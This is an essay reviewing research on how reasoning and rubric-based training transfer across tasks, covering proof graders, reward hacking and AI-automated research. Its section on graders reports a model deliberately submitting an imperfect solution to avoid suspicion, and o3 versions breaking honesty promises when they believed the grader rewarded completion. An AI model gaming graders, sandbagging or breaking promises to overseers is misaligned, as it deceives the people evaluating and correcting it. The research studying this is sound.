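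Training on more checkable questions did not improve performance in open-ended conversation. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 230,000 questions with short reference answers, in subjects from physics to finance. Their four-billion-parameter model has the same starting point as the one in the table but was trained on 46 times as many prompts. It scores 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

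The large improvement in mathematics from chat training is more surprising, because mathematics and statistics make up only 4.4 percent of the Chat prompts, although technology and computing make up another 24 percent. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from the preferences it was trained on. The improvement came at least partly from better reasoning. On MATH500, the share of problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 percent to 20.0 percent after chat training and to 19.6 percent after mathematics training, while formatting errors stayed below 2 percent.

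*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a similar pattern for on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student model on text the student writes. Students trained only on programming or science prompts still generally improved at mathematics. The topic of the prompts evidently matters less for mathematics than for conversation.

### Training on both

Developers can combine the two kinds of training. When Yin and colleagues mixed Math and Chat prompts in equal parts and used the reward model for both, the trained model scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. Using the verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score to 81.0 but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 46.5. The Arena-Hard score barely changed.

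Some models were trained in two stages. Training on mathematics with a verifier, then on chat with the reward model, gave the best mathematics result of any four-billion-parameter run, 83.2 on MATH500. That run also scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2 for chat training alone. When chat training came first, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. The two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others, which partly explains their high scores.

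The trade-off between mathematics and conversation is therefore small, and a company can get most of the possible gains in both. But it needs a reward that works for conversation, which mathematics training does not provide.

### Length, style and the judge's taste

Judges tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers, and the chat-trained model writes more. Its median AlpacaEval response is 729 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 440 for the models trained with a verifier. AlpacaEval already adjusts for length. On Arena-Hard, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting reduces the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one only from 15.2 points to 14.2.

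The judge and the reward model may share biases, which is harder to rule out. Chat training trains a model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. If the judge has the same biases, chat training looks better than it is, and the 45 percent figure understates how much mathematics training helped by comparison.

As a check, Yin and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again. The order stayed the same, but the scores were far lower. On AlpacaEval, chat training scored 21.9 and mathematics training 8.9. They did not report a Gemini score for the starting model, so the exact share of the chat-training gain that mathematics training delivered is unknown. It is at most 41 percent (8.9/21.9), which assumes the starting model scored zero. These scores therefore give no reason to think that the first judge understated transfer. However, both judges are AI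 systems, and no people rated the responses.

### Learning to answer at all

A model with no training as an assistant often fails at conversation for trivial reasons. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 percent of the starting model's responses hit the length limit, and mathematics training reduced this to 3.2 percent. A model that learns to address the question and stop will win many more comparisons, even if its judgement is no better.

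The timing fits this explanation. After one pass over the mathematics problems, the AlpacaEval score was 3.0. It reached 27.2 after five passes and then rose only to 29.9 over the next ten. (The model that practised on Web questions with a verifier improved for longer, from 27.6 to 35.1 over the same ten passes.)

A better test would start from a model that already behaves like an assistant, and Yin and colleagues include one in an appendix. Mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1. Mathematics training thus produced about 17 percent of the gain from chat training, and about 6 percent on Arena-Hard. Commercial models have all been trained as assistants, so in this respect the Llama result is more relevant to them than the 45 percent figure. But mathematics training raised Llama's MATH500 score only from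 43.6 to 46.8, so there was not much improvement to transfer.

A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a stronger model's solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. One version of the data included the long reasoning that led to each solution, and the other kept only the final write-up. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 14.7 to 66.0 percent on the 2024 AIME with the reasoning included, but only to 17.0 percent with the write-ups alone. On AlpacaEval, where a reward model scored the responses, the write-ups helped more. The model's score rose from 0.53 to 2.11 with the write-ups alone, compared with 1.42 with the reasoning included. Two other base models showed the same pattern, presumably because the write-ups are good examples of how an assistant answers. The experiment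 used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it shows that training on mathematics problems can improve conversation without much improvement in mathematical ability.

The same effect probably inflates the best-known earlier result. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They measured transfer with an index, the average relative gain on other benchmarks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. On four tasks that need little reasoning, the index was +29 percent after reinforcement learning and −41 percent after training to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning generalises well and imitation does not, and this conclusion became widely accepted.

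But nearly nine tenths of the relative gain behind the +29 percent index comes from one benchmark, CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182 percent. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5 percent. A 14-billion-parameter model should answer more than a tenth of such questions correctly, so the low starting score probably reflects the form of its answers more than its comprehension. All four benchmarks also have answer keys or automatic checks, so the study did not test open-ended work.

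Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later trained the same base model on the same mathematics problems, with their own settings. The CoQA score rose even further, from 11.8 to 53.6, but accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 66.2 to 59.6, where Huan and colleagues had found a slight improvement. Gemma-3-12B, which had already been trained as an assistant, improved at using software tools but got worse at graduate-level science questions, while the Qwen model did the opposite. Transfer of this kind evidently happens, but it is hard to predict.

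Imitation can also transfer better than the 2025 result implied. Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak transfer after one pass over their data, but when they continued training for eight passes, several scores outside mathematics fell at first and then rose above their starting level. The mathematics training also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after they produced a justification for doing so in their reasoning.

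### Drawing out ability or creating it

Training may improve a model by teaching it something new or by making it more reliable at what it could already do. To tell which, researchers give the untrained and trained models many attempts at each problem and count how many problems each model solves at least once. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

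In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the untrained model nearly caught up with the trained one when both had more attempts. On 90 AIME problems, mathematics training almost doubled the success rate for a single attempt, from 7.7 to 14.3 percent. With 32 attempts, the untrained model solved 33.3 percent of the problems and the trained one 38.9 percent. Only 15 updates on about 1,000 Chat prompts raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5 to 83.5. The model can't have learned to program from so little chat, so it must already have had most of the ability.

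Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, mathematics training doubled the single-attempt success rate of Qwen3-14B-Base, but the untrained model solved more problems within 1,024 attempts, 90 percent against 83 percent. On the 2025 exam, the trained model solved more, 83 percent against 77 percent. Each exam has only 30 problems, so both gaps amount to two problems. A model can also guess correctly in that many attempts, because every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. A puzzle called BoxNet gives clearer evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve. The untrained model rarely solved it, and mathematics training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

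The same researchers compared the methods that the two models used on 240 questions, with 16 responses per question from each model. Training reduced the average number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the trained model's responses used a method that did not appear among the untrained model's 16. Those methods may not be new, because a method that the untrained model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from a set of 16 responses 44 percent of the time.

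Cheng and colleagues explain transfer with a model in which a response first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In an idealised limit, training keeps only the strategies that similar training problems favour, and preserves the untrained model's preferences among them. Let P₀ be the untrained model's probabilities, S the strategies that survive, and M the strategies that work on a new task. If every working strategy succeeds, the chance of success on the new task becomes

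P₀(S ∩ M) / P₀(S).

Suppose the untrained model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and mathematics training eliminates C while leaving A and B in the same proportion. If only B works on the new task, success rises from 30 percent to 30/80, or 37.5 percent. If only C works, success falls from 20 percent to zero. The same training can therefore improve performance on one task and reduce it on another without adding any new strategy.

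If this account is roughly right, mathematics training could improve a model's research taste only if the model had already learned good ways of judging research from its first training on human text, and mathematics rewarded something similar. Some improvement would still be possible, because human text contains a great deal of good judgement, but there is no obvious way for mathematics training to take the model beyond that judgement.

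*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that training can do more than bring out abilities a model already has. After imitation and reinforcement learning on logic puzzles alone, the share of very hard mathematics problems a model solved within 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. The imitation stage may have introduced some of the new ability, and 32 attempts are too few to show what the untrained model could have solved with more.

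### Distance between subjects

Transfer is also incomplete between tasks that all have answer keys. Ma and colleagues compared models trained on their full set of questions with models trained only on the mathematical ones. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, the mathematics-only models achieved 82 and 86 percent of the gain from the full set, depending on model size. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, they achieved only 41 and 56 percent. These figures are close to the 45 percent for AlpacaEval, even though a program can grade SuperGPQA. Training on mathematics may therefore improve conversation less partly because the two subjects are far apart, not only because conversation is hard to verify.

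Training on a closer task might then work better. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on word-association puzzles improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, including story writing and humour. Most of the test tasks were unlike the puzzles. The gains were modest, and smaller models improved less consistently.

Transfer can also fail between closely related subjects. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on mathematics did not generalise to programming, or the reverse. Those models learned by imitation, and some had no earlier training on ordinary language. The Qwen model in the main experiment had extensive pre-training, and mathematics training raised its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by 24 points. Transfer between the two subjects may therefore depend on pre-training.

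*Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a collection of programming tasks can approximate the scores on any benchmark as closely as one likes. The proof relies on the fact that a programming test can check for any exact output. Imitating a judge of essays this way would require already knowing what score each essay deserves. The theorem concerns measurement and does not imply that practice at programming makes a model better at writing essays.

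### Larger models

The main experiment used models of three to eight billion parameters, which answered in a single turn without extended reasoning. Frontier models are far larger, reason at length and work for hours with tools. None of the studies above varies the prompts and the reward separately on a frontier model.

The closest laboratory data come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores at each stage of training for a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. A stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the 2024 AIME score from 59.0 to 74.0. AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8, and Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage added reward models for general requests. AIME then rose by less than two points, but AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3.

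This is the same pattern as in the small models, at more than a hundred times the size. The comparison is not controlled, because the stages differed in length and data. The company also built its reward model by using another model to compare responses in Arena-Hard's prompt format, which probably raised scores on that benchmark.

*R2-Write* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models, using extended reasoning, with counterparts that answer directly. Reasoning improved scores on two creative-writing benchmarks, but by much less than it improved scores in mathematics. The gain was again positive but smaller on tasks without an answer key.

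DeepSeek's experience also shows why a company can't make up the difference just by training more with a reward model. Guo and colleagues used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

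## Training on work that has no answer key: proof graders, rubrics and learned judges

A company that wants better work in fields without an answer key can wait for skill to spread from mathematics, or it can build a grader for that work and train against it. The reward model is one such grader, but DeepSeek could use it only briefly. Since 2025 researchers have tried to build graders that can be used for longer. An early success in mathematical proof led to disagreement about what it had shown.

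### Prose proofs at the 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, credited "new techniques that make LLMs a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks". He contrasted Olympiad proofs, which run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, with AIME answers, which a program can check at once.

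OpenAI did not publish the techniques, so outsiders could argue only about the result. Sceptics objected that proofs are a poor example of hard-to-verify work, because anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check it. They suggested that training might have given the model something like an internal proof checker, which would not help it run a project or handle a negotiation. Specialised systems had already done well on Olympiad problems, so success there did not require general ability. The sceptics also thought the model's proofs were badly written, and writing quality is the one feature of a proof that is hard to verify.

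Others replied that Brown had claimed only that proofs are much harder to check than numbers, which is true. The possibility of formal checking also mattered less if OpenAI had made little use of it in training.

The two sides meant different things by "hard to verify". Checking an Olympiad proof takes a lot of time, but competent graders who spend that time usually give the same mark. More time doesn't settle disagreements about fiction. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which expert readers of creative writing reached an agreement score of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The Olympiad result was good evidence that training can work when checking is slow, but weak evidence about work on which experts disagree.

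### How a trained proof grader works

In November 2025 DeepSeek published a method for achieving a similar result in the paper *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Human experts first scored proofs that a model had written for contest problems, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or missing details, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a grader. The grader reads a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the grader's reward is

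1 − |s′ − s|,

so it earns the full reward for matching the expert and half for being one grade out.

Under this rule, a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it lists doesn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader to check whether the faults in the first one's reports were real and justified the score. The first grader's reward is multiplied by the second grader's rating of its report, so inventing a fault now reduces the reward.

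The finished grader supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model must also mark its own work, and its total reward is

R = 0.76 R_proof + 0.24 R_self,

where R_proof is the grader's score for the proof and R_self depends on the accuracy of the model's own assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly identifies the flaw earns 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it earns nothing. The best strategy is to find the errors and fix them before finishing.

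As the proofs improve, the remaining errors get subtler and an old grader starts to miss them. DeepSeek dealt with this by having the grader read each new proof many times and the second grader confirm any faults. Those verdicts became new training data, and by the last rounds they had replaced human marking. The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. With a great deal of computing time, it also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard exam for North American undergraduates.

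Small error rates matter a lot on hard problems. Suppose a grader accepts 95 percent of correct proofs and 5 percent of wrong ones. When half of all attempts are correct, 95 percent of the accepted proofs are correct. When only one attempt in a hundred is correct, the share is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16,

and most of the reward goes to wrong proofs that look right. Repeated readings by one model help only partly, because they often share a blind spot.

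### Writing the criteria down

DeepSeek's grader rests on expert marks that other experts would mostly endorse. For a medical question or a short story, developers more often use a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues set out the approach in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2026). Someone, usually a language model, writes a list of criteria for a good response. A judge model reads each response and decides which criteria it meets. A program then combines the verdicts into one reward, for example as a weighted average:

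r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Take a question about chest pain. Naming the emergency symptoms might carry a weight of 1.0, advising prompt medical attention 0.7, and avoiding jargon 0.3. A response that does the first and the last earns 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole list and give a single score between 0 and 1.

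A rubric makes the grader's standards explicit and splits a vague question (is this good advice?) into narrower ones that a model can answer more reliably. But it is still a proxy metric, because nobody can list everything that makes a story good, and a model trained on the rubric will learn to exploit whatever the list leaves out.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for reward models in 2023. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the imitations and tracked what the large model thought of the results. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, the improvement in true quality was approximately

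R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. True quality rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then declines while the proxy score continues to climb. If α is three times β, the peak comes at a distance of about 7.4, and by a distance of about 20 the whole gain has gone. A better proxy moves the peak further out.

Much the same happens with rubrics. Motwani and colleagues trained models to write fiction that satisfied a single criterion, such as a coherent plot. Performance on that criterion kept improving over 200 training steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. When they trained on a full but fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but how often a judge preferred the stories to the untrained model's did not consistently improve. The trained model also repeated phrases more, and a few stories contained stray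 words in other languages.

### Changing the criteria during training

If each criterion is useful for about a hundred steps, one remedy is to bring in a new one every hundred steps. Motwani and colleagues do this and combine it with a second change, replacing scores with comparisons. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt. A judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. The newest criterion counts for half of the total reward, and all the earlier ones share the other half equally. A story that beats six of seven rivals on the newest criterion and three of seven on each earlier one receives

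½ × 6/7 + ½ × 3/7 ≈ 0.64.

Comparisons help because they always produce a winner, even between stories that would score about the same. With scores alone, once every story gets nine out of ten, the rewards are nearly equal and the model has almost nothing to learn from.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the method needs no human ratings and no stronger model. This can work only if the model can recognise stories better than those it usually writes. To test that, the researchers had the model write N stories, compare them all in pairs and pick its favourite. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated the favourite above a single ordinary attempt more than half the time, even with N = 2, and the advantage grew with N and with the size of the model.

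The table compares versions of the method on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The FictionBench column shows the share of comparisons each version won against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2. HealthBench tests answers to health questions, and its consensus subset uses only criteria that several medical professionals have endorsed. Both HealthBench columns show improvement over the untrained model, in percent.

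| Grader | FictionBench | HealthBench | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | 57.5 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6 | – | – |
| Separate rubric for each question | – | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| Changing criteria, scores | 55.7 | 13.4 | 23.9 |
| Changing criteria, comparisons | 73.9 | 14.6 | 25.4 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from using comparisons in fiction and from changing the criteria in health. Motwani and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A judge can decide fairly objectively whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, so scores already work well for health, while the clarity of a plot is easier to judge by comparing two stories. So even for work without an answer key, the best kind of grader depends on how checkable the individual criteria are.

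Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they too preferred the trained model's, choosing them 70.5 percent of the time. All three chose the same story in 70.8 percent of the pairs. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5 percent of the time, they would have agreed on only about 38 percent of the pairs, so their choices had some common basis.

Results on other measures are weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59 percent of direct comparisons but gave them slightly lower rubric scores than the untrained model's, 40.0 against 40.8. On another writing benchmark, the win rate ranged from 51 to 72 percent depending on the random order of the criteria. The trained model also still lost most comparisons with larger untrained models from the same family, winning 40 percent against one twice its size and 28 percent against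 one with 14 billion parameters. Before training it had won 12 and 2 percent. That is a large improvement for a small model, but it doesn't show whether the method would make a frontier model better than the best human writers. The judge doesn't improve during training, so the writer should eventually reach a point where the judge can't recognize further improvements.

### Turning a good answer into a checklist

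Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, dispense with the judge during training. They start from good answers to each prompt, three of them, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A language model picks out the main points of each answer and the keywords that express them. From then on a program does the grading. For each point, it finds the keywords in the response and calculates

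length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list.

A common subsequence is a run of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, possibly with others in between. Suppose the reference mentions *insulin*, *glucose* and *liver*, and a response mentions *glucose*, *insulin*, *liver* and *liver* again. The longest common subsequence has two words and the longer list has four, so the score is 0.5. The response loses marks for order and repetition. Other small programs check length and formatting, and the final reward averages the content and style scores.

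The researchers averaged the results of five benchmarks of open-ended instructions. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model with no further training scored 9.6. Training with the keyword reward raised this to 31.1, compared with 28.8 for a strong reward model and 28.3 for a rubric judge modelled on *Rubrics as Rewards*. Preparing the checklists cost $21.36 in fees, and the grading added less than 1 percent to the training time. (Training on mathematics alone reached 22.6, another case of partial transfer.)

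The gain depended heavily on the exact form of the reward. Jiang and colleagues kept the same references and keywords but ignored order and repetition, scoring answers only by the share of keywords present. The average fell to 17.8, which erased more than half of the gain, because the model had learned to write long, padded answers that happened to include the keywords.

The method also has a ceiling, because the reward measures resemblance to a reference and can't give an answer credit for being better than that reference. A false answer can still score well if it uses the right words. Imitating 100,000 reference answers brought the same model to 30.5, almost as high as the keyword reward did with 10,000 prompts, so the method looks like an efficient way to learn from good examples.

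### Can models write the criteria themselves?

All of these methods require someone to decide what to reward. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper led by researchers at Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose training models to write better with rubrics aligned with human experts. They also describe an experiment that shows why expert input may still be necessary.

The researchers asked an AI agent to build benchmarks. For each one, the agent chose an ability to measure, wrote ten tasks and set the marking criteria. It had ten rounds to make the benchmark harder without making it worse. Low scores can also come from impossible tasks or broken marking scripts, so AI judges reviewed each version for faults. In one version, they found that the evidence files gave away the answers. In another, they found that a source supposedly from a textbook chapter was really the home page of a university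 department.

Without human guidance, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building it, scored 98.0 out of 100. That leaves almost no room for improvement through training. When a person specified in one sentence that the benchmark should test whether a rebuttal answers a reviewer's criticism, Claude scored 83.1. When the agent had detailed instructions and a curated set of sources, Claude scored 65.9. Detailed guidance made less difference for a second benchmark, on recognising research ideas that lead nowhere, where it lowered Claude's score from 90.7 to 84.4.

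The unaided figure comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, so the comparison between brief and detailed guidance is more reliable. That comparison suggests that in late 2026 models could do most of the work of building a grader but were much weaker at deciding what was worth grading. Li and colleagues expect this to change as models improve.

### When the model learns about its grader

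Because training reinforces whatever scores well, a model can exploit a rubric without any notion that the rubric exists. Some models also reason about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

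Such cases don't show how common the tendency is. When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that seeks to do the task well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders and observing whether the models' behaviour changed.

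They changed the beliefs by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Suppose the documents say that the grader favours one style of code, and the model adopts it. This could mean that the model wants to please the grader, or that it assumes users would like the same style. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

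(rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when users prefer A).

A positive difference means the model favors the grader. The researchers deliberately trained models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and a check on short programming tasks correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor that it will be honest, then finds that it can complete the job only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion and the leadership prefers honesty, and 24 percent of the time after learning the opposite. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew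 from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended largely on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

The pattern also appeared with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users and leadership, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved. The researchers also measured versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader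 by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results come from coding tasks and from models without safety training, so they don't show how often a released product would behave this way, but they are directly relevant to the plan to train with rubrics and judges. In formal mathematics, satisfying the grader is nearly the same as solving the problem, but an essay can satisfy its rubric and still be bad, and a model that aims at the rubric will exploit the difference. More varied training would not necessarily fix this, because working out what the grader rewards succeeds on almost every task. Højmark and colleagues also warn that high scores on alignment tests become less informative, since such a model would try to pass those too. Once it works without a grader, nothing ensures that it behaves as its developers intended.

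### Whether the missing data can only come from deployment

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) applies this to AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre. Reed predicts that they would do better and better on their tests without becoming much better at anything outside the data centre. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that superhuman ability in most other fields would quickly follow.

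Reed assumes that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and thinks that for most jobs the material for practice doesn't exist. The internet contains a vast amount of code, which is a direct record of programmers' work. It also contains plenty of advice about negotiation, but almost no step-by-step records of negotiations and their outcomes. Training on such advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help, because the necessary data has not been recorded.

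Reed gives two reasons to doubt that simulation could fill the gap. First, an AI cannot tell whether its simulation of an unfamiliar job is accurate unless it has access to the real one. Second, some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody, including the buyers, knows how buyers will respond to a new product before it goes on sale, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. Here Reed borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect. Reed also doubts that isolated AI researchers could design a system that learns everything quickly once released, because they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which design learns best. On this view, the necessary data will arrive only as companies use AI throughout the economy.

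The best reply is that companies can buy much of the data that Reed says is missing, at least for jobs that an expert can set up and mark, so they need not wait for deployment. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, describes an industry worth about $10 billion that produces simulated work for training. AI laboratories buy these simulations by the thousand. For a cross-border buyout, for example, an expert in such deals would put together realistic documents and spreadsheets and write the criteria for success.

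Reed draws the opposite lesson from these environments. One supplier, Mechanize, describes an engineer spending a week to correct a single weakness in a frontier model. To Reed, this looks like AI taking over the economy slowly, one task at a time. But invertedpassion argues that AI agents are already improving every part of the process and could take over steps such as interviewing the expert. If a week's work shrinks to an hour, progress could be fast even if it still comes one task at a time.

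The reply works less well against the argument from Hayek. A buyout can meet an expert's rubric and still lose money five years later. Elections, wars and new products can be graded reliably only by their outcomes, which a rubric can only help predict. Even invertedpassion, who thinks a crude form of self-improvement has already begun, expects the resulting superintelligence to be much better at some things than others.

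Reed's argument is weakest for AI research. A lab can run experiments on computers it already owns and get real results, so it can generate its own practice material without selling anything. If Reed is right about everything else, an AI system will probably keep getting better at AI research, while its skill at negotiation will improve only as fast as people let it negotiate.

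## Software and the sciences: progress where answers are costlier to check

Reed expects AI to improve fastest where it can generate its own practice. Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, made a similar forecast in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025). It dates from the second half of 2025 and is now old enough to compare with events. Hilton thought it plausible that for several years around 2030 AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most office jobs. Hilton counted an AI as "vastly superhuman" if it could take a problem that a human mathematician could have solved in about ten years and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. Hilton thought AI might reach that standard within four to eight years, even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research.

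Hilton's main reason was that a program can easily check mathematics. Beyond that, superhuman skill seemed to need only a way to generate suitable problems automatically and a reliable way to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. AI was much less impressive at running a small business. Hilton expected some skill to transfer to such work, but thought that companies would eventually have to collect slow, expensive feedback from the real world. Building the means to collect it might take years, so Hilton considered a lag of two to five years or more "quite plausible". Revenue also suggested a lag. AI companies then earned about 0.01 percent of world output, and even two tenfold increases, each taking four years, would raise that to only 1 percent by 2033.

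In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned the assumption that AI would not speed up AI research, arguing that an AI with superhuman skill at everything easy to check would do so substantially. Greenblatt added that automating research engineering alone might make AI progress three times as fast. Greenblatt still found Hilton's conclusion plausible, and more plausible if the part about office jobs were replaced with "can't yet fully automate AI R&D". Another commenter doubted that formal translation was necessary, because models might learn to check ordinary proofs reliably and then apply the same skill to software. Hilton replied that easily checked software would probably stay close to mathematics, but that most work in the economy was harder to check.

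The mathematical half of the forecast is ahead of schedule, since the Riemann hypothesis was settled little more than a year later. But AI may not have met Hilton's full standard, because OpenAI's October model failed on most of the problems it attempted, and nobody knows how many of those a person could have solved in ten years. It is too soon to judge the predicted lag.

### Why tests carry an AI through a long project

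Greenblatt returned to the subject in early 2026 with a Redwood Research essay on software engineering (SWE), *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It focuses on tasks that are easy and inexpensive to verify and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that the models publicly available on 1 March could complete half of such tasks even when the work would take a person between a month and several years. This time horizon, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate, was about 20 times the one on METR's standard tasks. Greenblatt had expected it to be four times as long. By the end of 2026, Greenblatt expected a horizon of years to decades at 50 percent success, but only hours or days at 90 percent.

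The AI gets this far by writing a set of tests and then revising its program until the tests pass. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them. A simple calculation shows how much this is worth. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in a share ε of its steps, and notices and repairs a share c of those mistakes. It completes n steps without a lasting mistake with probability

(1 − ε(1 − c))^n,

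which falls to one half at about n = 0.69 / (ε(1 − c)). If ε is 1 percent and the AI repairs nothing, it gets through 69 steps. If it repairs 90 percent of its mistakes it gets through about 690, and at 99 percent about 6,900, although it makes mistakes as often as before. As c approaches 1, the length grows without limit. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling of the horizon on these tasks to come more easily than the last.

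In this calculation, the task length at 90 percent success is always about a seventh of the length at 50 percent. Greenblatt's gap between years and days is far wider. That fits the essay's remark that success varies mostly from task to task, since the AI does well on some tasks and fails at others almost regardless of their length.

For some tasks, the company can train the AI against a check that the AI can't run while working, for example because it relies on a hidden answer key. Greenblatt thinks AI performs much worse on these tasks than on those where it can run the check itself, and that the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. If so, much of AI's strength in software comes from having tests to run while working, and that strength won't transfer to tasks with nothing to run, however general the underlying skill.

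Greenblatt also tested a team of AI agents on two software projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years, giving them one or two hours' worth of written guidance. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One product came close to a commercial program in some respects but fell short in others, and the code was poor. The agents often chose the wrong priorities or stopped too early, but another round of work usually made up for this.

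AI systems did much worse when asked to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of the time on small adjustments, and had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. In small safety research projects, Greenblatt found that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle.

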